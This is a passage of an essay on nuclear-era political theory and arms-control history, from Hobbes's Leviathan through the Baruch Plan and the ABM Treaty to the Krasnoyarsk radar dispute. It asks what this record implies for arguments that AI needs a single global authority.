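# Was the nuclear order anarchy or a partial world government, and what follows for AI?

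## Anarchy, government and the space between them

The nuclear order is the set of arrangements under which states have held nuclear weapons since 1945. It includes the arsenals, the threats of retaliation, the alliances, and the treaties and inspections that limit which weapons each state may have. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, although the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them during the Cold War. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, and no world government has ever had authority over the states that own them.

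People draw opposite lessons from this. On one reading, the great powers lived for eight decades with weapons that could have ended them and avoided nuclear war with each other, though nobody was in charge. This would mean that order is possible without a sovereign, even with the most destructive technology anyone had built. On the other reading, somebody was partly in charge. Washington and Moscow signed treaties that capped their own arsenals, inspectors counted other countries' uranium, and the two superpowers strongly influenced which of their allies got the bomb. That looks like a patchy government, so its success doesn't show that order is possible without one.

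In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, the political theorist Daniel Deudney (2024) asks what political arrangements security and liberty need in the nuclear era. He calls this the nuclear-political question and sorts the answers into schools he names repair, reform and revolution. Repairers treat the bomb as one more weapon that good strategy can handle. Reformers rely on deterrence (the threat of a retaliation so terrible that nobody attacks) and want arms control to steady it. Revolutionists think the state system itself has to change. Many of them also favour arms control, but they describe it differently. Reformers think a treaty makes anarchy safer and leaves it in place, while Deudney sees treaties as early steps in building another kind of world order. Even a long list of treaties will not settle which reading is right, because the same treaty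 can be evidence for either.

The same disagreement now appears in arguments about AI. In *pause at least after unipolarity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that the United States in 2000 policed the world system, though not quite as a formal world government. Another is sceptical and gives more weight to the nature of the weapons and to a treaty that capped missile defences.

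### Hobbes's argument

The case for a sovereign is much older than the bomb. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes built it from a picture of people living without government, a condition known as the state of nature.

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because people are equal in ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want something only one can have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to join forces and take it.

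The next cause of conflict is fear, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", meaning distrust. He argues that when anybody might attack, the most reasonable course is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. A few real aggressors are enough to start this. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours would gladly live within modest bounds, but they cannot survive for long by only defending themselves, so they must expand too.

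Besides fear, Hobbes names two causes of quarrel: competition for gain and sensitivity about reputation, which he calls glory. Hedley Bull's *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981) takes fear, in the sense of a rational expectation of future insecurity, to be the main cause. David Singh Grewal's *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* goes further, arguing that the people in Hobbes's story need not be aggressive at all. They disagree about what counts as a threat, each judges for himself, and some strike early to be safe. A sovereign must therefore decide for everyone what counts as a danger, as well as punish offenders.

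For Hobbes, war includes any period when people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has any assurance that they won't. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By this definition, eighty years without a nuclear exchange do not yet amount to peace.

Nobody farms, builds or trades much under such conditions, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Reason suggests terms of peace, but as Bull explains, Hobbes thinks people must act on them only where it is safe to do so. In the state of nature it often is not, because whoever lays down his weapons first may be the only one to do it. People therefore need a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, which Hobbes calls the sovereign, or Leviathan. He asks readers who find this too gloomy what opinion of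 their neighbours they show when they lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own servants and children, even though they live under laws and armed officers.

### Why Hobbes stopped at the border

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that anyone had ever lived this way, and he answered partly with the example of kings. Sovereigns face one another in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies in each other's countries. Hobbes never asks for a king over the kings, though his argument seems to call for one if this is a state of war. He says only that rulers, by holding this posture, protect the industry of their subjects, so the misery of lone individuals does not follow.

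Bull reads the remark as saying that, for Hobbes, anarchy among states may have been worth accepting, because the sovereigns who create it also make a decent life possible at home. Bull also gives reasons why states can bear anarchy better than people can. People have to sleep, fall ill and grow old, as Spinoza pointed out, while a state can post a guard all night. A single blow can kill a person, but according to the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, war always came as a series of blows with time to reconsider between them, and a beaten state could hope to recover. Geography also protects some states more than others, so an island power has had less to fear than Belgium. Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign because everyone is equally vulnerable to everyone else, so each of these differences somewhat weakens the argument when it is applied to states.

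Grewal has another explanation. He thinks Hobbes expected a well-ordered state to calm its citizens' passions and to have little inclination toward aggressive war, so the same remedy would work at home and abroad. He grants that this reading takes some reconstruction, because Hobbes wrote so little on the subject. On either account, anyone who uses Hobbes to argue for a world government is extending his argument.

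Once nuclear weapons existed, many people extended Hobbes's argument to states. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two American realists (the school that sees world politics as a struggle for power among states), concluded around 1960 that the new weapons had made a world state logically necessary. In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka named this reasoning the Nuclear World Government Argument. It holds that nuclear weapons remove the exemption Hobbes had granted to states. A nuclear attack can be the single blow that Clausewitz ruled out, and it can destroy a whole people along with its government, leaving nobody to recover. In *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022), Henrik Skaug Sætra uses this point against the philosopher Charles Beitz, who had denied that strong states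 are vulnerable in the way Hobbes's individuals are. Sætra adds that rulers, as individuals, were vulnerable to assassination long before 1945.

Bull raised the nuclear question himself but stopped short of the conclusion. He observed that most states cannot destroy every other state, and that the spread of nuclear weapons had not made countries equally vulnerable. Fear had frozen the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators rather than driving them to seek a common ruler, and many people took their new vulnerability for a guarantee of peace.

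He seems right that the exemption shrinks but doesn't vanish. Any country within reach of a large arsenal can no longer hope to recover from defeat. The old inequality is gone only among the countries that own such arsenals. Belgium, for example, is as exposed as ever and has no bomb of its own to retaliate with. The subjects' industry flourished throughout the Cold War, though this depended on avoiding nuclear war.

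### Words for kinds of order

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority above states can compel them. It does not mean disorder. Bull describes a tradition, named after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in which states with no government above them still form a society, with law, diplomacy and trade. In a hierarchy, order comes from some actors' authority to command others, as in an army.

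Negarchy is Deudney's word for order that comes from mutual restraints on all the parties, with no one in command. The Carnegie Council's review of his book *Bounding Power* treats it as a third basic form, alongside anarchy and hierarchy. A small example is two business partners whose safe opens only when both turn their keys. Neither can give the other orders or empty the safe alone.

A world state is a single authority with a legitimate monopoly on major weapons worldwide. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Campbell Craig borrows a fuller definition from the theorist Alexander Wendt, which has four criteria: a monopoly on force, acceptance by those under it that this force is legitimate, the power to make and enforce law, and the capacity to act as one agent. Craig considers the monopoly essential because a world government without it could not make a nuclear-armed country obey. Partial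 government is authoritative control over some actors or matters, short of a world state.

The term "world government" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defined it as all humankind under one common political authority and added that arguably none had ever existed. The current version reports that some writers think one already exists or is on its way. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, distinguishes a world state, which hardly anyone studies because it does not exist, from a looser sense in which everyone who studies international organisations is studying world government.

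Either definition of government can settle the nuclear dispute before anyone looks at the record. If every standing agreement counts as government, the nuclear order was governed, but the claim is nearly empty. If only a monopoly of weapons counts, the order was anarchic by definition, regardless of decades of inspections and arms limits. It is better to set the label aside for now and ask about particular governing powers.

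### Four tests of government

A government in Hobbes's sense can compel even the strongest person under it. In a town where one mill employs half the voters, there is such a government if the court can make the mill's owner pay a fine against his will. If the police ticket everyone except him, the town has something less, even if it is orderly.

One test of government is whether its rules hold when a party would gain by breaking them. Drivers would keep to one side of the road even without police, because they would crash otherwise. There is better evidence that a rule holds when a landlord with a tenant paying 800 a month is offered 1,200 by someone else and still waits for the lease to end. Much of the nuclear dispute is about whether any rules restrain states in this way. Craig maintains that nuclear-armed states hold back because they fear retaliation, and that institutions restrain them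 no more than they did sixty years ago. The test is hard to apply because a state that keeps a treaty may have wanted to do so anyway. The informative cases are those where a government plainly wanted to exceed a limit, whether or not it did.

Anarchy and government differ partly in who has custody of the weapons. The members of one shooting club might lock their rifles in the club's armoury and sign them out, while the members of another keep theirs at home and promise to fire them only at the range. The second club's members may keep that promise for thirty years, but they would still have their rifles at hand if they decided to break it.

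Powerful states could rule weaker ones without being governed themselves, just as parents can set a bedtime for their children without having one of their own.

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. The household has firm rule over its weaker members but nobody to compel the strongest, so calling it "governed" or "anarchic" is misleading without saying for whom. Partial government covers mixed cases like this, which can differ a good deal from one another.

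### The Leviathan argument for AI

Writers have recently extended Hobbes's reasoning to AI. Sætra mentions some who think that AI and other inventions make a change in world order more urgent, though he prefers to treat the problem as old. The newsletter essay *lev ai athan* describes the remedy in Hobbes's terms. Just as the sovereign had a monopoly on violence, an AI Leviathan would have a monopoly on certain decisive capabilities, so that no person or rogue AI could destroy the world. The argument for such an authority has three premises.

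1. Advanced AI will give a number of states, companies or even private people the means to cause a catastrophe from which the victims could not recover.
2. Actors with no common power over them cannot restrain such a technology for long. Distrust pushes each of them to race ahead or strike first, and promises that nobody enforces give way.
3. Only a single authority with control over AI everywhere can supply the missing common power.

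If all three premises are true, the world needs that authority, whatever its drawbacks. Each premise has an earlier version in chapter 13: the equality of people who can kill one another, the logic of anticipation, and the sovereign.

The nuclear case is meant to refute premise 2. Rivals who deeply distrusted each other and had no ruler above them held a technology of the relevant kind, and they restrained it for eighty years. If the premise says that restraint without a common power *cannot* last, one clear counterexample is enough to disprove it.

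Defenders of the premise can answer in two ways. One is to weaken it to the claim that restraint of this kind will probably fail sooner or later. Craig holds something close to this view about nuclear weapons, arguing that anarchy and arsenals together point to an eventual war. The record since 1945 is weaker evidence against this claim than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war were a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 would be no great surprise. The chance of avoiding one for 300 years would be about 5 per cent.

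They can instead argue that the nuclear order is not a clear counterexample because it was partially governed. If treaties, inspections and alliance control provided the restraint, then nuclear weapons were never left to actors with no common power over them, and premise 2 survives. But no single authority controlled every warhead, and if such incomplete government was enough, premise 3 is doubtful.

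## 1945 to 1962: plans for an atomic authority and why they failed

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic energy needed international control. The Soviet Union agreed the next month, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries to work out how. For the rest of that year governments argued over designs for an agency that would have taken the bomb, or the means of making it, away from states. By Hobbes's argument, they would need such an agency and would have great trouble trusting one another enough to build it.

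### An agency that would own the uranium

Five consultants drew up the American design for a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three consultants from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, on 16 March. It was published on 28 March, according to a State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

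The consultants first considered letting each country run its own mines and reactors, on the promise that it would not make bombs, with inspectors to check. They unanimously rejected this. Most of the steps from ore to a power reactor are also steps from ore to a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant was for. A single plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students, and the work would be so dreary that few good people would take it. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Worst of all, countries that meant to keep their word would still suspect their neighbours, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

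This is the diffidence Hobbes described, and Barnard and colleagues wanted to deal with it by taking the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would do all the mining, run the refineries, hold the stockpiles, and build and operate every plant that could make bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no country that cheated could know more about them than the Authority did.

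Countries and private firms could do the rest under licence. A university, for example, could run a small research reactor on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority's engineers would visit to help, and the lease would give them a right of access. The fuel would be "denatured", or treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

The scheme depended on controlling uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to somebody who already has uranium, so whoever controlled uranium would control atomic energy. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever the miners intended. The consultants thought a secret programme large enough to matter, from mine to bomb, would be impossible to hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such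 as the International Court, which might then ask the country to let the Authority's people in.

The Authority would have had very little force of its own. Its plants would stand on national soil, and the consultants admitted that no guard could hold a plant against the country around it. A UN guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lead over the others. A seizure would also warn the other countries and give them time to arm. The design would therefore clearly have given the Authority custody of the weapons, but it hardly attempted to give it command over the strongest countries. If the arrangement broke down, the world would return to anarchy with some warning and with the main powers roughly level.

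That level start was years away. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, production plants later, and explosives last, and the United States would release its secrets on the same timetable. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants also required that a country such as the United States remain relatively secure if the plan failed. They pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, which would leave the country in "a favorable position" after a breakdown. All of this was in a pamphlet on public sale for 20 cents, so people in Moscow could read it too.

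### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept most of the consultants' design for the Authority, though he warned that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safeguard. His main addition was punishment, which he placed "at the very heart" of the matter.

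Baruch listed five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, and suggested that individuals might answer for these crimes as they had at Nuremberg. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed, so any of the five could protect itself with a veto. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic cases. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for a long debate.

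The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock "pursuant to the terms of the treaty" and hand over its know-how only once this system was working effectively and the punishments were settled.

Baruch's version is much closer to Hobbes's sovereign, since its laws bind even the strongest states, which cannot block its penalties. But it is unclear who would have enforced a penalty against a great power. Baruch's team discussed this with American officers on 22 August without settling it, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946). John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, asked how anyone would deal with a violator if no bombs existed. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council to call on. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another delegation member, doubted that other countries would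 accept that, and thought that either a UN force should hold the bombs or nobody should. General Cabell suggested dividing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone. Others objected that a great power could veto their use and that bombs in pieces would not be ready at once. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a nation would have more to gain by getting them. Another member of the delegation answered that a world without bombs would have more warning time.

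The same notes help explain some of the Soviet distrust. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the stages to take at least five years. Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee, a group of great-power officers who reported to the Security Council, should certify when each stage was complete. He saw it as an advantage that this would keep the veto. Any of the five powers could then have held up a stage, but delay would have suited the United States, the only country that already had bombs. The Americans were thus considering a veto over their own disarmament while asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment.

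### The Soviet draft and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch five days later, on 19 June, with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which covered weapons based on atomic energy. States would promise not to make or use them. According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), states would also destroy all finished and unfinished atomic weapons within three months. Only the United States had any at the time.

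Moscow at first offered so little on inspection that in October one of its own scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the internal debate through Stalin's papers. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later. The new bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

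Gromyko gave the fullest defence of this position on 14 February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that the ban should not wait for a detailed control system, which would take a long time to work out. Countries had outlawed poison gas in war, he said, so they could also outlaw a weapon that was even more dangerous to civilians. He agreed that violators must be punished, and he was willing to let the inspecting body take some decisions by majority. But he insisted that sanctions go through the Security Council, with all five powers agreeing. He complained that dropping this rule would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the most likely violators. That assumption was reasonable, since they were the countries best able to build bombs.

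The Commission approved Baruch's proposals, as part of its report, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was almost certainly on 30 December 1946, although the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, gives the 31st. According to the UN Security Council record, Gromyko spoke on the draft report on the 30th, and the chairman sent the finished report to the Council on the 31st. A newspaper story of the time, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, describes Gromyko renewing his demand for a ban on the morning the report passed. The Security Council never adopted the plan, although Craig places the vote there. The Soviet Union could have vetoed it in the Council, which in March 1947 only asked the Commission for a second report. Debate continued into 1948 without result.

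### Why each side refused

The two proposals differed most in the order of their steps. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory, hand over its uranium and abandon its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons for years. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its weapons within three months and then wait for an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Either plan would leave one side exposed in the meantime, and Hobbes says that people will not lay down their arms if doing so exposes them. Dividing the process into stages did not help much because the Americans had finished bombs to give up, while the Soviets had secrecy and a programme that might produce bombs later. There was no obvious way to match a partial concession by one side with an equal one by the other.

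The Americans worried most about cheating. Craig quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, as holding that even a "99% guarantee" against it was not good enough. They were asked, in a paper in the State Department files, to agree that no realistic system of inspection was yet apparent. Groves told the August meeting that it would not be hard to hide any of the processes used at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, inside a large industrial works. The consultants had thought roughly the opposite. The US army was also shrinking fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe. OSTI notes that the bomb made up for this, and that Washington would not surrender it without adequate controls.

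The Chiefs' rejection of odds of 99 to 1 is understandable if only the risks of agreeing are counted. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of leaving one's country disarmed before an armed enemy is a good bet only if that disaster is less than 99 times as bad as a successful agreement is good. A general who thinks the disaster would end the country will not accept it. But refusing also carried risks, and Barnard and colleagues had asked readers to compare the danger of evasion with the danger of abandoning the world to national atomic armament. An arms race with a 2 per cent chance of an equally bad disaster would be worse than the agreement the Chiefs turned down, unless it brought some large benefit of its own. The Chiefs' standard also rules out nearly any agreement between rivals, since no inspector can promise certainty.

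Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Craig argues that Stalin expected any effective authority to be a *Pax Americana*, a peace under American rule. Only the United States could have staffed a worldwide inspectorate in 1946 or supplied the forces to invade a violator. Washington also knew about the Soviet programme, and Stalin was aware of this. The Soviet Union would probably have been the first country accused under the new rules, with no veto to protect it. The vote in the Commission gives this fear some support, because it suggests that the Soviet Union could count only on Poland in a body without a veto.

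Perhaps no redrafting of the plan would have helped. The Wilson Center reports that Gromyko, some forty years later, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection, but it fits the date of the Soviet programme. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* claims that the Americans who drafted the plan quietly intended it to fail and leave both countries free to carry on. The August notes only partly support this. Hancock ruled out any compromise on basic principles, and Groves wanted the talks to look patient and fair whether or not the Russians would accept, so that the world would support the United States if they refused. These men would not bend and were prepared for a refusal, but the notes do not show that they wanted one. Eberstadt was anxious that nobody should think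 the plan had been made unacceptable on purpose, and the delegation had no alternative ready.

The failure to agree on an atomic authority in 1946 fits Hobbes's view that rivals will not disarm on promises alone, but it also shows a problem with his remedy, a common power over them. To set one up by agreement, each side had to trust the other through years of transition, and rivals who trusted each other that much would have had less need of a common power.

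### World government or war

After the war, many people outside government believed that only a world state could prevent a third world war with atomic weapons. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* lists Albert Einstein, the university president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson among those who wanted one created immediately. The campaign still had mainstream attention in 1950, when *Reader's Digest* was serialising a book by the advocate Emery Reves and a Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism.

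Einstein and his allies hoped that countries would agree to it. Hobbes had allowed for another route, in which a conqueror makes people submit, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell came close to proposing it. Lippincott recounts in *Russell's leviathan* that Russell argued the United States might use its monopoly of atomic bombs to force the Soviet Union to give up making its own. Lippincott lists seven public statements between September 1945 and January 1948, two of them speeches in the House of Lords. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* goes further and says that Russell wanted to wage war on the Soviet Union. In Lippincott's account he advocated a threat, but the difference is smaller than it looks, since such a threat does little unless the other side believes it.

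Lippincott traces the reasoning in these statements back through three decades of Russell's work, though Russell did not name Hobbes in them. From 1916 on, Russell held that a world government would need enough armed force to overwhelm any nation or group of nations, and he expected it to grow out of one country's dominance rather than general good sense. In 1929 he compared states to feudal barons, who kept attacking one another until a king made them submit. In his *History of Western Philosophy*, published in 1945, he wrote that whatever is valid in Hobbes's case for government is also valid for international government. Russell's biographer Alan Ryan complained that reasoning like this doesn't explain how people already caught in a war of all against all could get out. The threat was an answer of sorts, since the strongest party would force the others out of that war.

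Russell's ultimatum could work only while one side had the bomb. Acheson's committee had seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one within five years. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, four years after Stalin's crash programme began. The United States had never issued the ultimatum, and after the test it would have been threatening a country that could make the same threat in return.

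### Morgenthau's world state

Hans Morgenthau, the American realist, came late to the idea of a world state. In 1947 he had warned that one might be a "totalitarian monster". Long-range missiles and thermonuclear bombs, which are far more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, changed his mind. Craig traces the change through Morgenthau's writings. In 1957 Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee that effective disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government", because without one any country could hide some weapons, and everybody knew it. By 1960 he had in mind a world state that would merge all national sovereignties and hold a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

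He did not campaign for it, though. On Craig's account, Morgenthau thought that countries arm because they are competing for power, so they have to settle that competition before they can disarm. While the Cold War lasted, neither superpower would create an authority stronger than itself that it could not control. The only quick ways to a single authority were for the United States to disarm alone and leave Moscow unopposed, or for the West to follow Russell's logic and conquer the Soviet Union, which now had a large nuclear arsenal. Morgenthau found both unacceptable. He recommended diplomacy, limited settlements and arms control, and expected the competition to end only when one system had shown that it could better meet human aspirations. During the 1960s he turned most of his energy to opposing the Vietnam War.

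Deudney gives a different explanation for Morgenthau's failure to develop the idea. He says Morgenthau feared that a world state would be a tyranny and could not imagine a world order that didn't resemble a nation-state. Craig argues that Deudney misreads the record. Morgenthau's remark about a monster dates from 1947, before the new weapons, and by 1960 he treated tyranny as a problem to solve in building a world state rather than a reason not to build one. Craig accepts that Morgenthau pictured something like a nation-state, but says this was because he thought only a monopoly of weapons would work.

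Craig has the better explanation of why Morgenthau held back from advocating a world state, which is that the Cold War stood in the way. But Craig dismisses the fear of tyranny too quickly. In a 1960 passage that Craig himself quotes, Morgenthau asks how atomic power can pass to supranational institutions without submerging nations in "a universal tyranny". Morgenthau had no answer, so the fear remained. The distinction matters for the larger argument because a world state might become possible after the Cold War if the rivalry was the obstacle, but tyranny would be as much of a danger under friendly governments as under hostile ones.

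### Seventeen years without an authority

By the end of 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons, and no international body had custody of any warheads. Whatever power the United States and the Soviet Union had over weaker countries, no court or council could make either of them do anything about its arsenal, and no treaty limited how many weapons they could build.

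By 1962 there had been no world government, no nuclear war, and no full-scale war between the two superpowers. The forecast of world government or war had failed, at least in its urgent form. These years are the most useful in the record for anyone who thinks nuclear weapons can be restrained without a sovereign, because the treaties and inspections that might count as a partial government had hardly begun. Hobbes's logic of anticipation suggests that a country with a nuclear monopoly will strike before its rival catches up, but the United States did not do so during its four years of monopoly. It could not have been deterred by Soviet bombs, because there weren't any, though the Soviet army in Europe may have been part of the reason.

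Still, seventeen years is a short period. If the risk of nuclear war had been 4 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 50 per cent. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

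## 1963 to 1991: treaties that bound the two superpowers

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, the American and Soviet leaders, could take twelve hours to arrive. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and over the next three decades the two governments signed a series of agreements about their arsenals. These were bargains through which the superpowers restrained each other, and either could leave. None set up an authority over both countries, as Baruch's plan would have done.

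The two superpowers were far from equal in weapons at the start. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* lists 156 intercontinental missiles, 144 submarine missiles and 1,300 long-range bombers for the United States, with over 6,000 warheads. The Soviet Union had 44 intercontinental missiles, 97 submarine missiles and 155 long-range bombers, with about 300 warheads.

The first agreement, in June 1963, set up the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow, so that the leaders no longer had to rely on slow letters. It did not require either leader to use the link or to tell the truth on it.

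In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but these are harder to detect, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections a year to allow on their own soil. Washington asked for seven and Moscow offered three, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside. The American consultants of 1946 had struggled with how to inspect a country that might be hiding something, and the test ban avoided that problem by forbidding less. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the treaty, and they did so underground. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it peaked at 31,255 warheads, according to Pentagon figures that Tsui (2000) quotes in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*.

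### An agreement to stay vulnerable

By the end of the 1960s each superpower had a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and destroy the attacker. Both were also working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Strategists at the time had a good argument against these systems, which Miller sets out in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 200 interceptors. The interceptors would achieve little against all 1,000 warheads. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900, only 100 are left for retaliation, and the interceptors might stop most of them. A weak defence is therefore most useful to whoever attacks first. Anticipating this, the country with 1,000 warheads will build more, which costs less than building interceptors, and both countries will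 have spent money without becoming safer.

The SALT talks on limiting these weapons began in 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow. One was an interim deal that capped missile launchers for five years. A NATO document (1973) gives the ceilings for land-based missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The ceilings for submarine missiles were 656 and 740, which the two countries could raise to 710 and 950 by retiring older launchers. The deal did not limit bombers, where the Americans were well ahead, and barely limited the quality of the missiles.

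The other agreement was the ABM Treaty, which had no end date. In the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. It could defend two areas, the capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A protocol in 1974 cut this to one area, and the Soviet Union chose Moscow while the United States chose a missile field. Neither could develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A hundred interceptors could do very little against thousands of warheads, so each government had agreed to leave nearly all of its own people open to retaliation.

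The treaty also restricted radars. Interceptors need large radars to guide them, and these take years to build. A country could therefore build the radars first, claim they had another purpose, and quickly add the interceptors later. To prevent this, the treaty required new radars for early warning of a missile attack to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward.

Each side checked on the other by "national technical means", the treaty's term for chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide things from them. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues had estimated that one uranium plant would need 300 inspectors. By 1972, each side could use satellites to check rules about objects big enough to see from orbit, such as missile silos and large radars, without sending anyone across a border.

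Disputes went to a new body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegates from the two countries discussed suspected violations, ambiguous cases and possible amendments. It could not rule on who was right or, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, impose sanctions, though the two governments kept talking there when their other diplomacy broke down. Each country could block anything it disliked, whereas Baruch's plan had centered on swift punishment that no country could veto.

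Either country could also leave the treaty on six months' notice. It had to describe the "extraordinary events" that had endangered its supreme interests, but it alone decided whether events qualified. In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone judges for himself what counts as a danger, and the superpowers still did so under the treaty. They also kept control of their own weapons.

The arrangement worked quietly for about ten years. Whenever the United States raised a case in the commission, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or gave information that eased American concern, according to Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of*. Most of the disputes were about ambiguous parts of the treaty. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes how the two sides settled them by writing agreed statements, for instance on what counts as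 testing a radar or missile "in ABM mode". In 1977 the two sides reviewed the treaty together and found that it needed no amendment.

This is a good record for a body with no powers, but neither government badly wanted what the treaty forbade. The United States shut down its one permitted missile defence site in 1976, within months of finishing it. A harder case came up in 1983.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

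The Soviet Union had a gap in its early-warning network to the north-east. A legal radar to fill it would have had to be somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was harsh and there was no infrastructure to support construction. Building near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, was much easier. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, draws on the account of two former Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov. They report that officials argued over the site for some time before the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff swung the decision to Krasnoyarsk, mainly to save money. If asked, Soviet officials were to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

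The United States detected the radar in July 1983. General Richard Ellis, the American delegate to the commission, told his Soviet counterpart that it violated the treaty, according to a classified report described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The report also rejected the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Prominent American supporters of arms control agreed that the radar was illegal, including Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the 1972 agreements.

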